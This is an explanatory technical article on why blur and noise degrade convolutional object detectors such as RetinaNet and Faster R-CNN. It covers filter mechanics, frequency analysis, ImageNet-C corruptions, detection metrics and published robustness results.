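# Why blur and noise make convolutional object detectors fail

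## What is a convolutional object detector, and what do blur and noise do to an image?

An object detector is a program that takes a picture and returns a list of boxes, each with a class name such as "car" or "dog" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The task is easier for an image classifier, which gives one label to the whole picture without locating the object. The standard detectors of the past decade are convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters over the image in successive layers and compute the boxes from the filter outputs.

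Convolutional object detectors fail on blurred and noisy images, often when a person can still see the objects. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) found in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* that common detectors reached only 30–60% of their normal performance on a mix of corrupted images. The usual explanation is that blur and noise disturb the edge features in the first layers, and that the errors then grow through the deeper layers. Checking this explanation requires some familiarity with those layers and with edges in images.

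### From pixels to boxes

RetinaNet is a good example because its design is fairly simple and Michaelis and colleagues tested it. Suppose it receives a 640 × 640 pixel colour image. The input is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, here scaled from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright).

The basic operation is convolution. A filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3 for each input channel. The network lays it over one spot in the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products:

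y[i, j] = b + Σ w[c, u, v] · x[c, i+u, j+v]

The sum runs over the input channels c and the small offsets u and v, and b is a constant. The result y is the activation at position (i, j), and repeating the sum at every position gives a map of activations. A one-row filter with weights (−1, 0, 1) gives 0 wherever the image is flat and 0.6 where brightness steps up from 0.2 to 0.8. Training sets the weights, and many first-layer filters end up looking roughly like this edge detector.

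Batch normalisation comes next. It rescales each channel:

z = γ · (y − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here γ and β are learned, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the channel over the current batch of images. In normal use, they are fixed averages from training. So if blur or noise shifts a channel's mean or spread, the layer still normalizes it with the mean and variance from clean images.

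The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative number with 0. Ignoring the rescaling, an edge that gave 0.6 passes through unchanged, but its mirror image gave −0.6 and becomes 0, so a second filter with opposite weights has to detect it. Without a non-linear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one large convolution, however many layers it had.

Networks also shrink their maps. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small window, and a convolution with stride 2 computes its output at every second position. Either typically halves the map's width and height. RetinaNet's backbone is usually ResNet-50, a 50-layer network built from blocks that add their input to their output. Its first convolution and a pooling step reduce the 640-pixel image to a map 160 positions wide, and later stages reduce it to 80, 40 and 20. Neighboring positions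 in the last map are 32 pixels apart in the image, and each holds 2,048 activations that depend on an area much wider than 32 pixels.

Deep maps like this are good for identifying objects but poor for locating them exactly. The feature pyramid is meant to fix this by combining deeper maps with shallower ones. It brings the 80-, 40- and 20-wide maps to a common 256 channels, enlarges each deeper map by a factor of two and adds it to the shallower one. RetinaNet also derives two coarser maps, 10 and 5 wide, for very large objects. The pyramid also means that an error in a fairly shallow map can reach the output either through all the deeper layers or directly across the pyramid.

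The detection head is a short stack of convolutions that runs over all five maps. At each position it uses nine reference boxes, called anchors, of different sizes and shapes. For each anchor it outputs one score per class and four numbers that move and stretch the anchor into a predicted box. If an anchor has centre x₀ and width w₀, and the head outputs t and q, the predicted centre is x₀ + w₀·t and the predicted width is w₀·exp(q). The vertical centre and height follow the same rule. The five maps have 8,525 positions in total, so the head produces 76,725 candidate boxes per image.

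Nearly all of those candidates are background, and a score threshold, often 0.05, removes most of them. The rest still include many near-duplicate boxes around the same object, which non-maximum suppression removes. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the highest-scoring box left. The detector outputs the boxes that were kept.

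RetinaNet is a one-stage detector, which scores boxes across the whole image in a single pass. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may hold an object, then runs a second head on the features from each region. Transformer detectors such as DETR (detection transformer) use attention layers, which let every position in a feature map use information from every other position. They output a fixed-size set of boxes, usually without non-maximum suppression.

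### Blur as an average, noise as a random term

Blur is itself a convolution. Every pixel of the blurred image is a weighted average of its neighbours in the sharp one:

y[i, j] = Σ k[u, v] · x[i−u, j−v], with Σ k[u, v] = 1

The grid of weights k is the blur kernel. *Blur Filters*, a chapter of an online MIT computer-vision textbook, explains that weights that sum to 1 leave the picture's mean brightness unchanged, so the blur reduces only the detail.

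Types of blur differ in the shape of the kernel. Gaussian blur weights nearby pixels more than distant ones, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of s pixels. At s = 2, a bright line one pixel wide keeps about 20% of its contrast. Defocus blur, from a lens focused at the wrong distance, spreads each point into a roughly even disc. Motion blur averages pixels along the path that the camera or the object travelled while the shutter was open. It removes edges that cross that path but mostly preserves edges parallel to it, so a car moving sideways keeps its roof line but loses the vertical edges of its doors.

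Noise adds a random term to each pixel value:

y[i, j] = x[i, j] + n[i, j]

With Gaussian noise, n is drawn from a bell curve whose standard deviation is the same at every pixel, whatever the picture shows. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) associates Gaussian noise with low light. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) names two sources of it in camera sensors, the amplifier and the light itself.

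The second of these is shot noise. Light arrives as separate photons, and a pixel that collects 30 on average will sometimes collect 24 or 37. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If a pixel of full brightness 1 corresponds to an average of N photons, a pixel of brightness x has noise with a standard deviation of √(x/N). At N = 60, that is 0.04 for a dark pixel of brightness 0.1 and 0.12 for a bright one of 0.9. The noise is larger in the bright pixel, but it is about 14% of that pixel's brightness, compared with 41% for the dark pixel.

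Impulse noise replaces a random few pixel values with 0 (black) or 1 (white), as a bit error can, and leaves the rest unchanged. The formula above still applies, but n now depends on the image, because at each replaced pixel it equals the new value minus the original.

### The frequency view

Blur and noise change individual pixels in different ways, but spatial frequency lets us compare them. Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns, and a pattern's frequency is the number of cycles it completes per pixel. Stripes that repeat every 20 pixels have a frequency of 0.05. The finest pattern along a row of pixels alternates from one pixel to the next and has a frequency of 0.5. Sharp edges and fine texture depend on high frequencies.

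Convolution has a handy property here, which is that it multiplies each frequency by a fixed factor. *Blur Filters* derives that factor for the Gaussian kernel, and with frequency f in cycles per pixel it becomes

exp(−2π²s²f²)

At s = 2 and f = 0.05, the exponent is −0.197 and the factor is 0.82, so broad stripes keep 82% of their contrast. At f = 0.25, where stripes repeat every four pixels, the exponent is −4.93 and the factor is 0.007. A contrast of 0.4 then drops to 0.003, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image.

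Other kernels can weaken a coarse pattern more than a finer one. *Blur Filters* gives the example of the plain three-pixel average, which erases a wave that repeats every three pixels but lets the finest alternating pattern through at a third of its strength, with light and dark swapped. Defocus behaves similarly. A disc of radius 3 pixels completely cancels frequencies near 0.2, while slightly higher frequencies come through weakened and with their contrast reversed.

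Noise has no such preference. If every pixel's random term is independent of its neighbours', the noise has equal power on average at every frequency, and the name for this is white noise. Images are nothing like that. Their power P falls with frequency roughly as

P(f) ∝ 1 / f²

According to *On Advances in Statistical Modeling of Natural Images*, television engineers first observed this in the 1950s, and vision researchers found it again for natural scenes in the late 1980s. The exponent varies slightly with the type of image, but the finding has held up well. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports a slope close to −2 across 12,000 image patches, over a more than tenfold range of frequencies. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) reports −2.0 ± 0.1 for patches of a single photograph, but notes that camera calibration, optical blur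 and processing affect the highest frequencies. One explanation, which *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) takes from earlier work, is that a scene is a collage of independent objects whose sizes also follow a power law.

Under a 1/f² law in two dimensions, every doubling of frequency contains the same total power. An image 256 pixels wide has seven doublings between one cycle per image width and 0.5 cycles per pixel, so an ideal image that follows this law has a seventh of its power above 0.25 cycles per pixel. White noise has about 80% of its power in that range. As noise increases, it therefore obscures fine detail long before it obscures large shapes.

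The table quantifies this for the five severity levels of a standard test set. The noise and blur settings come from YAMLE, a software library with an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, and the other values are calculated from those settings. The crossover column is for an ideal 256-pixel image that follows the 1/f² law exactly and has pixel values with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Severity | Gaussian noise, standard deviation | Noise is stronger than the image above (cycles per pixel) | Gaussian blur, s (pixels) | Strength kept at 0.05 | Strength kept at 0.10 |
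|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 1 | 95% | 82% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 2 | 82% | 45% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 3 | 64% | 17% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 4 | 45% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 6 | 17% | 0.1% |

At severity 5, noise dominates every pattern that repeats in less than about ten pixels, and blur removes nearly all of the same patterns. Blur and noise can also produce pixel errors of similar size. On the ideal image, a blur of s = 2 changes pixel values by about 0.11 (root mean square), between the errors for noise severities 1 and 2. But blur error is concentrated where the original image had detail and is close to zero in flat areas, while Gaussian noise adds the same amount of error everywhere.

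Real test images show much the same pattern. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) averaged the spectra of the 32-by-32-pixel photographs in CIFAR-10 and of the changes that each corruption makes to them. The photographs had most of their strength at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise was spread evenly across all frequencies. Many of the blurs mainly removed or altered high frequencies, and fog and contrast changes affected low ones.

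The spectrum doesn't fully explain how a corruption affects a network, though. Yin and colleagues also trained a convolutional classifier on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog, and its accuracy on the heaviest real fog corruption fell from 74% to 46%. A spectrum gives the strength of each frequency but not how the waves line up with one another, and the network was evidently sensitive to more than the strengths.

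### The fifteen corruptions of ImageNet-C

Before 2019, researchers mostly chose their own blurs and noises, which made results hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich fixed a common set and applied it to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs for classification. They named the result ImageNet-C. It has 15 corruptions in four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse.
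- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 test conditions. None is adversarial, meaning that nobody tuned it to fool a particular network. Gaussian blur, the easiest to analyse, is in a group of four separate from these 15, along with speckle noise, spatter and saturation. Researchers may use those four while they develop a method. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask that nobody train on the main 15, because they are meant to measure how a network performs on corruptions it was not trained on.

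The corruptions get much stronger from severity 1 to severity 5. In the YAMLE copy, shot noise goes from 60 photons at full brightness down to 3. Impulse noise replaces 3% of values at severity 1 and 27% at severity 5. Because it treats red, green and blue separately, about 61% of pixels have at least one wrong channel at severity 5. The defocus disc grows from a radius of 3 pixels to 10, which raises the number of pixels averaged from 29 to 317. Motion blur runs along a line of 21 to 41 pixels at a random angle, though YAMLE's developers rewrote that routine and it may not match the original exactly.

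The test images differ slightly from what the formulas would produce, for two reasons. The code clips values to the range from 0 to 1, so at the highest Gaussian noise level about 19% of mid-grey values become pure black or pure white. Hendrycks and Dietterich also saved every image as a lightly compressed JPEG, which adds slight compression damage. Wang and colleagues object more broadly that synthetic corruptions like these do not cover everything that happens in the real world. Later test sets add other distortions, or use the 3D geometry of the scene to make blur and fog more realistic.

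Michaelis and colleagues adapted the 15 corruptions to images of any size and applied them to three detection datasets. PASCAL VOC and COCO contain everyday photographs, and Cityscapes contains street scenes. An object's size in pixels matters more in detection than in classification. A 2-pixel blur hardly affects a car 300 pixels wide but removes most of the detail inside a pedestrian 12 pixels wide.

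### Scoring a detector

A classifier's label is right or wrong. A predicted box can be partly right, so the first thing to settle is how much overlap counts. The standard measure is intersection over union:

IoU = area shared by the two boxes / area they cover together

If a true box is 100 by 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far right, the two share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. With boxes of 30 by 30 pixels, the same 20-pixel error gives an IoU of 300 / 1,500, or 0.20.

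Average precision (AP) builds on this. For one class, the scoring program sorts all the predicted boxes by confidence and goes down the list. A box is a hit if its IoU with a true box not yet matched reaches a threshold, and a false alarm otherwise. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are hits, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

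AP = ∫ p(r) dr, for r from 0 to 1

where p(r) is the best precision available at recall r or higher. Suppose there are four true objects and the list reads hit, hit, false alarm, hit, with the fourth object missed. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, then 0. The area is 0.5 + 0.1875, or about 0.69. If blur pushes the score of that last hit below the threshold, AP drops to 0.50.

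For PASCAL VOC, Michaelis and colleagues use AP50, which has a single IoU threshold of 0.50 and is averaged over classes. For COCO and Cityscapes, they use the stricter COCO AP, which is also averaged over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The box with an IoU of 0.67 counts as correct under AP50 but passes only four of the ten COCO thresholds. COCO AP therefore falls when boxes become less accurate, even if the detector finds every object, so the two kinds of score should not share a table column.

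To sum up a detector's behaviour under corruption, Michaelis and colleagues define mean performance under corruption, mPC, and relative performance under corruption, rPC. With P(c, s) as the AP (or AP50) on corruption c at severity s,

mPC = (1/75) · Σ P(c, s)

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

where the sum runs over all 15 corruptions and 5 severities. A detector with a clean AP of 40 and an average of 20 over the 75 conditions has an mPC of 20 and an rPC of 50%. The two can disagree about which detector is better. One with a clean AP of 50 and an mPC of 23 wins on mPC, yet its rPC is only 46%, so it has lost a larger share of what it could do.

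Both measures are too coarse to isolate the effects of blur and noise, because only seven of the fifteen corruptions are blur or noise. A detector could raise its mPC by improving only on snow and JPEG compression. Claims about blur or noise need the separate P(c, s) scores.

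## How much detection accuracy do blur and noise cost?

Michaelis and colleagues made the reference measurements for detectors. Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and a feature pyramid scored 36.3 AP on clean COCO images and an average of 18.2 under corruption, keeping 50% of its clean score. On Cityscapes, which has many small objects, it fell from 36.4 to 12.2 AP and kept 33%. On PASCAL VOC it fell from 80.5 to 48.6 and kept 60%. The PASCAL VOC scores are AP50, however, which can count a badly placed box as correct, so some of the advantage over COCO may come from the scoring rather than easier pictures.

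Most other convolutional detectors also lost about half their score on COCO:

| Detector | Clean AP | mPC | rPC | AP points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% | 18.1 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 50.1% | 17.8 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.3 | 18.7 | 50.1% | 18.6 |
| Cascade R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 49.7% | 20.3 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade, ResNeXt-101 | 50.6 | 32.7 | 64.7% | 17.9 |

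Hybrid Task Cascade was the strongest detector in the group, and by rPC it seems far more robust than the rest. But it lost about as many AP points as they did. Michaelis and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed only the backbone: for most corruptions, a stronger backbone raised the corrupted score by about as much as the clean one. If corruption takes a fixed d points off a clean AP of P, then

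rPC = (P − d) / P = 1 − d/P

With d = 18, a detector with a clean AP of 36 keeps 50% of it, and one with a clean AP of 50.6 keeps 64%, almost exactly what Hybrid Task Cascade kept. So a higher rPC can come from better clean accuracy alone. The formula fits Cascade R-CNN less well, predicting 55% against a measured 49.7%. That detector's gain on clean images comes from a better head, not a better backbone.

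Unlike the other corruptions, blur did not lower accuracy by a fixed amount, so a detector's improvement on clean images is a less reliable guide to its improvement on blurred images than on noisy ones.

Exact scores for blur and noise alone are harder to find, because Michaelis and colleagues plot the results for each corruption but tabulate only the averages. As evidence that blur and noise are especially harmful, they cite a 2016 test by Dodge and Karam, who found four convolutional image classifiers particularly vulnerable to blur and Gaussian noise. Unlike detectors, these classifiers didn't have to locate objects.

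### Newer detectors

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) report more recent tests on COCO in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*. They applied one corruption at a time, at five severities, to the 5,000 COCO validation images. Their collection includes 19 corruptions in the ImageNet-C style, 24 from research on perceived image quality and 16 simulated camera or system faults. They tested three fast one-stage detectors from the same family, YOLOv9, YOLOv10 and YOLO11, and RT-DETR, a transformer detector designed for real-time use.

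In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) also tested these four detectors on a mixed set, in which each image has one type of corruption that gets stronger from level to level. All four lost accuracy as severity rose, following a similar trend. When the group tested YOLOv10 on each corruption separately, the loss varied a lot between types.

So newer designs still fail on corrupted images. It is harder to tell whether they keep a larger share of their clean AP, because both papers present the AP results as curves and heat maps, and the taxonomy paper uses the extra detectors to check that the trend holds, not to rank them. Even a clear rise in rPC would not necessarily mean that newer detectors lose fewer points. A detector with a clean AP of 52 would keep 65% of it if it still lost the 18 points that Faster R-CNN lost in 2019.

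RT-DETR is also a weak test of whether transformers avoid the problem, because the configuration that Becker and colleagues give has a convolutional backbone and adds attention only after it. YOLOv10 and YOLO11 also include attention modules. All four detectors get their first features from convolutions. Their similar losses are compatible with a problem that starts there but don't prove it, because the later parts of these networks could be equally sensitive.

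The five standard severities may also not go high enough for some corruptions. In the taxonomy paper, Becker and colleagues report that a detector can stay fairly stable up to severity 5 and then fail sharply under stronger corruption. A small accuracy loss at severity 5 could therefore mean that the detector is robust, or only that the test didn't include strong enough corruption.

### Pixel error is a poor guide to damage

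Michaelis and colleagues tested whether the corruptions that change pixels most also do the most harm to Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC. For each corruption, they compared rPC with the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared change in pixel value.

The correlation was 0.45 in the unexpected direction, meaning the detector tended to keep more of its score on corruptions with a larger pixel error. Structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of image quality that equals 1 for identical images, did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.48 in the expected direction. Both correlations are weak. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in rPC that a straight line would account for, 20% for RMSE and 23% for SSIM. If each of the 15 corruption types is one data point, neither correlation differs significantly from zero at the 5% level.

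SSIM compares small windows of the two images. Leaving out two small constants that prevent division by zero, it is

SSIM = [2·μ₁·μ₂ / (μ₁² + μ₂²)] · [2·σ₁₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)]

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean brightness of the window in each image, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances, and σ₁₂ is the covariance. Take a window with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. Brightening every pixel by 0.12 gives an RMSE of 0.12 and an SSIM of 0.98. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.12 has the same RMSE, but it raises the variance from 0.01 to 0.0244 without adding any covariance, and SSIM drops to 0.58.

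A convolutional filter also responds differently to the two changes. The edge filter (−1, 0, 1) subtracts one pixel from another, so a uniform brightening cancels out and the activation stays the same. A single white pixel in a flat area of brightness 0.4 produces activations of 0.6 and −0.6 on its two sides, and a real edge between 0.2 and 0.8 also produces 0.6.

Michaelis and colleagues explain their result along these lines. Fog and brightness change the whole image and leave local structure mostly alone, while impulse noise changes few pixels but does drastic damage. The measurements in the taxonomy paper by Becker and colleagues allow a check on COCO. They report pixel error as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, which converts to RMSE for pixel values between 0 and 1:

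RMSE = 10^(−PSNR/20)

They also report LPIPS, a learned measure of perceptual difference that compares a trained network's activations on the two images and is 0 when the images are identical. The RMSE values below are approximate because they are converted from PSNR averaged over all images.

| Corruption | RMSE at severity 1 / 3 / 5 | LPIPS at severity 1 / 3 / 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 / 0.16 / 0.29 | 0.33 / 0.51 / 0.66 |
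| Shot noise | 0.08 / 0.17 / 0.30 | 0.31 / 0.50 / 0.65 |
| Impulse noise | 0.10 / 0.17 / 0.30 | 0.31 / 0.49 / 0.66 |
| Defocus blur | 0.06 / 0.08 / 0.09 | 0.28 / 0.43 / 0.53 |
| Glass blur | 0.07 / 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.25 / 0.42 / 0.49 |
| Motion blur | 0.06 / 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.20 / 0.36 / 0.46 |
| Zoom blur | 0.11 / 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.40 / 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Fog | 0.20 / 0.24 / 0.26 | 0.21 / 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Brightness | 0.08 / 0.23 / 0.34 | 0.04 / 0.15 / 0.26 |

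Impulse noise is a weaker example than Michaelis and colleagues suggest. It changes few values, but by large amounts, and its pixel error is always close to that of Gaussian noise. Its error is lower than that of fog at severities 1 to 4 but higher at severity 5.

Blur is a better example of a large loss of detail that produces only a small pixel error. Defocus at severity 5 averages 317 pixels at a time, yet its RMSE of 0.09 is lower than that of Gaussian noise at severity 2 (0.11). Blur also produces a smaller pixel error in real photographs than in the ideal image of the previous section. A Gaussian blur of s = 2 gives an RMSE of about 0.06 on COCO, roughly half the value calculated for the ideal image.

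LPIPS ranks the corruptions quite differently from RMSE. Brightness at severity 5 has more than four times the RMSE of Gaussian noise at severity 1, but a lower LPIPS. This fits the explanation above, but it isn't independent evidence about people because LPIPS itself uses a neural network. Becker and colleagues use all three image measures to describe corruptions, not to predict detector accuracy.

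A measure built from the detector's own features ranks the damage better. In the *Self-Aware* paper, Becker and colleagues attached a small network to several layers of a detector's backbone and trained it to place images with the same kind of degradation close together, whatever the images showed. A new image's score is its distance from the average clean image. They then computed the AUROC, which is the probability that a random degraded image scores higher than a random clean one, with 50% being chance.

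Across 24 degradations at five severities, the AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.85 with YOLOv10's relative AP loss, but a linear correlation of only 0.41. Many of these 120 conditions were easy to rank, because the set includes very mild changes in brightness and colour alongside severe ones. The AUROC also can't be used to separate mild blur or noise from severe, because it was already above 99% at severity 1 for all seven blur and noise corruptions of ImageNet-C.

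The detector's own confidence is a much worse warning sign. The group used the confidence scores of the three highest-ranked detections in each image to guess whether the image was corrupted. The scores came from a version of RetinaNet that also estimates its uncertainty. The AUROC was 53% at severity 1 and 78% at severity 5. With a threshold that accepted 95% of clean images, this check missed 90% of the corrupted images at severity 1 and 53% at severity 5.

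### Noise and blur in the same image

A camera in dim light can produce blur and noise at once. A longer exposure reduces the noise by collecting more photons, but it increases the blur because a moving object's image travels further across the sensor while the shutter is open.

The trade-off follows from the formulas for shot noise and motion blur. Suppose an object moves at v pixels per second during an exposure of t seconds, leaving a streak of v·t pixels. Stripes of frequency f across the direction of motion keep a fraction |sin(πfvt) / (πfvt)| of their contrast. The photon count grows in proportion to t, so shot noise shrinks relative to the signal as 1/√t. The signal-to-noise ratio of the stripes is then proportional to

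√t · |sin(πfvt) / (πfvt)|

This is largest when the object moves about 37% of one stripe period during the exposure (fvt ≈ 0.37).

For a car that crosses the image at 600 pixels per second, the best exposure for details that repeat every 8 pixels is about 5 milliseconds, which gives a streak of 3 pixels. An exposure of 50 milliseconds collects ten times the light, but the streak grows to 30 pixels and the details keep only 6% of their contrast. Their signal-to-noise ratio falls to about a quarter of its value at 5 milliseconds. At 0.5 milliseconds the details are sharp, but the lack of light reduces the ratio to 40% of that value. For shapes that repeat every 40 pixels, the best exposure is about 25 milliseconds, so the exposure that best preserves the car's outline is too long for its fine detail.

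Brightening the picture afterwards doesn't help, since it multiplies the noise along with the signal. With electronic noise that doesn't depend on the light, the best exposure would be somewhat longer, because a longer exposure raises the signal but not that noise.

Moderate blur and moderate noise together can hide as much of a scene as severe noise alone. On the ideal 1/f² image, Gaussian noise at severity 2 is stronger than the scene above 0.30 cycles per pixel. Blurring the scene at severity 2 (s = 2) before adding the noise weakens the scene but not the noise, which lowers this crossover frequency to about 0.11. Noise alone reaches a similar crossover (0.10) only at severity 5. These figures are calculated from the image and are not measured AP, but they give reason to expect that detectors will lose more accuracy under the combination than the separate blur and noise scores suggest.

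ImageNet-C can't test that because it applies one corruption at a time. The main results in the taxonomy paper by Becker and colleagues also use single corruptions, although their software can chain several. They warn that a chained test has to state the order, because changing it can produce a very different image.

The order in which blur and noise are applied has a large effect. Lens and motion blur happen before the sensor records the light, so a realistic simulation adds the noise last. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.12 is added first, a Gaussian blur of s = 2 reduces it to about 0.017, leaving the image almost free of noise even though the nominal corruptions are the same. Noise-reduction software in a camera similarly averages neighbouring pixels, which removes grain but also fine detail.

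### What a severity level means

Comparing AP for noise and blur at the same severity level doesn't show which is worse, because the levels don't represent equal amounts of distortion. From severity 1 to severity 5 on COCO, the RMSE of Gaussian noise rises by a factor of 3.9, while that of defocus blur rises by a factor of 1.6. The noise level that matches a given blur also depends on the measure. The strongest defocus blur falls between Gaussian noise at severities 3 and 4 by LPIPS, but between severities 1 and 2 by RMSE.

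The severity levels are also uneven within a single corruption. Zoom blur starts near full strength, with an LPIPS of 0.40 at severity 1 that never exceeds 0.46 at higher severities. Glass blur has a slightly smaller pixel error at severity 2 than at severity 1, and at 4 than at 3, even though its LPIPS rises at every step. A curve of AP against severity can therefore have a kink caused by the corruption settings rather than the detector.

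Even the same name can hide different tests. Becker and colleagues compared the Gaussian blur of ImageNet-C with the Gaussian blur in a toolkit from research on perceived image quality:

| Severity | ImageNet-C version, PSNR | Image-quality version, PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 dB | 50.0 dB (no measurable change) |
| 2 | 24.3 dB | 35.6 dB |
| 3 | 22.9 dB | 27.4 dB |
| 4 | 21.9 dB | 24.2 dB |
| 5 | 20.8 dB | 21.3 dB |

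Severity 3 in the second toolkit is about as strong as severity 1 in the first. A detector could therefore look more robust in one paper than in another only because the blur was weaker.

The name COCO-C is similarly ambiguous, as Becker and colleagues point out. Michaelis and colleagues applied every corruption at every severity to every image. A later COCO-C applies only one corruption at one severity to each image, and another uses simulated camera faults instead of the ImageNet-C corruptions. AP values from the three versions are not directly comparable.

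The image measures also need some checking. At severity 5, the two versions of Gaussian blur have nearly the same PSNR, but one falls short of a perfect SSIM by 0.032 and the other by 0.393. This twelvefold difference suggests that the two SSIM calculations differed. The image-quality toolkit's table also lists a PSNR of 0.5 decibels for its strongest JPEG compression, which would mean an error nearly as large as turning every black pixel white and every white pixel black. PSNR and LPIPS for the ImageNet-C corruptions look more reliable. For example, Gaussian noise at severity 1 has a measured RMSE of 0.076, close to its nominal setting of 0.08.

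Studies also differ in the size at which the detector processes the image. Michaelis and colleagues enlarged COCO images until the shorter side was 800 pixels, while the 2026 tests used an input size of 640. The first method enlarges a 640 × 480 photograph by a factor of 1.67. Noise that varied from one pixel to the next becomes coarser before it reaches the first filter, and a blur of s = 2 becomes s = 3.3. The objects grow by the same factor, so no detail comes back, but the filters receive different patterns.

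None of this affects a comparison of two detectors on exactly the same corrupted images at the same input size. But claims that noise is worse than blur, or the reverse, need a stated physical setting, such as the number of photons or the width of the blur. One could also increase each corruption until a detector loses half its AP and report the setting at that point, which would avoid the arbitrary levels. The value of mPC also depends partly on how strong the benchmark's designers made each level.

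### Do synthetic corruptions predict real ones?

Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather images from BDD100k, a collection of driving videos labeled by weather and time of day. They tested it on 725 images each of clear weather, rain and snow. AP was 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. A second model, trained on daytime images, scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night.

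These losses are far smaller than the two-thirds that Faster R-CNN lost on the corrupted Cityscapes images, partly because the weather was often mild. Images labelled "rainy" frequently showed only a wet road. Night had a bigger effect, reducing AP to 72% of its daytime value, but headlights, dark backgrounds and different colours change the scene in ways that the noise and blur corruptions don't imitate. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the loss came from noise or motion blur.

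A more realistic fog test used Foggy Cityscapes, which adds artificial fog to real street photographs. AP fell from 36.4 to 30.2 in the lightest fog and 18.7 in the densest. This fog is still simulated, so the result shows that accuracy also drops in a more realistic synthetic test, but it doesn't measure the loss in real fog.

Michaelis and colleagues conclude that performance on synthetic and natural corruptions is connected, mainly because changing the training images improved both. But the gains differed greatly in size. Adding images repainted in artistic styles raised the mean corrupted AP on Cityscapes by 5.0 points. On BDD100k, it raised AP by 0.4 in rain, 0.6 in snow and 1.0 at night. The datasets differ, and the mild rain left little lost accuracy to recover, but in these results the benchmark gain is a better guide to whether accuracy improves in real conditions than to how much.

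The monitoring experiments in the *Self-Aware* paper also suggest that real bad weather doesn't shift a detector's features in quite the same way as simulated weather. Becker and colleagues could separate synthetic fog from clean images with an AUROC of about 99%. For real dense fog in the driving dataset Seeing Through Fog, the AUROC was 77% without weather effects in the training, and for heavy snow it was 69%. However, AUROC measures how recognisable the shift is, and an image that is hard to flag as degraded could still cause the detector to miss objects.

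The simulated camera faults that Becker and colleagues include in COCO-Degradation are the closest thing to a realistic reference for noise and blur. Two of them imitate damage to the image sensor, and even at severity 5 their RMSE is only 0.16 and 0.19. Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C reaches 0.16 at severity 3 and 0.29 at severity 5. A simulated failure of the focus motor reaches 0.08, about the same as Gaussian blur at severity 4. Becker and colleagues also chose their levels by judgement, so this comparison doesn't establish how bad real cameras get. But it suggests treating the AP at noise severities 4 and 5 as a stress test, and giving more attention to the lower levels when judging how a detector will do in ordinary use.

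## What do blur and noise do to edges and shapes in the first layers?

The first convolution in a detector works on small patches of pixels, 7 by 7 in ResNet-50 and 3 by 3 in VGG, an older family of classifiers. A patch that size usually contains only a piece of an object's edge or a spot of colour. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), trained first-layer filters often resemble detectors for oriented edges and blobs, whatever the network's task.

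### From edge filters to contours

The Sobel filter is a hand-designed edge detector that can stand in for the learned ones. It responds to vertical edges and extends the one-row edge filter from the first section to three rows: (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 1). A blob filter has positive weights in the middle and negative weights around them, or the reverse.

Learned filters often mix shape with colour. In *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Le and Kayal (2020) plotted the first-layer filters of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. One filter matched a diagonal edge between deep orange and light blue, and another matched the same diagonal between light orange and deep blue.

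A second-layer filter takes these edge maps as its input channels. A filter with positive weights at three vertically stacked positions in the vertical-edge map responds most strongly to an unbroken vertical line. One with positive weights in the vertical-edge map and at adjacent positions in the horizontal-edge map responds to a corner. Later layers combine lines and corners into curves, and then into parts such as a wheel or an ear.

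Le and Kayal measured how early a general edge detector appears in a trained VGG-16 classifier. They generated 10,000 edges in random colours for each of several angles, and as many patches of random noise. For every neuron, they picked the activation threshold that best separated edges from noise. The best first-layer neuron was right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best second-layer neuron reached 60–63%, depending on the angle, and the best third-layer neuron 87–98%. These are upper limits, because they chose each threshold on the test images.

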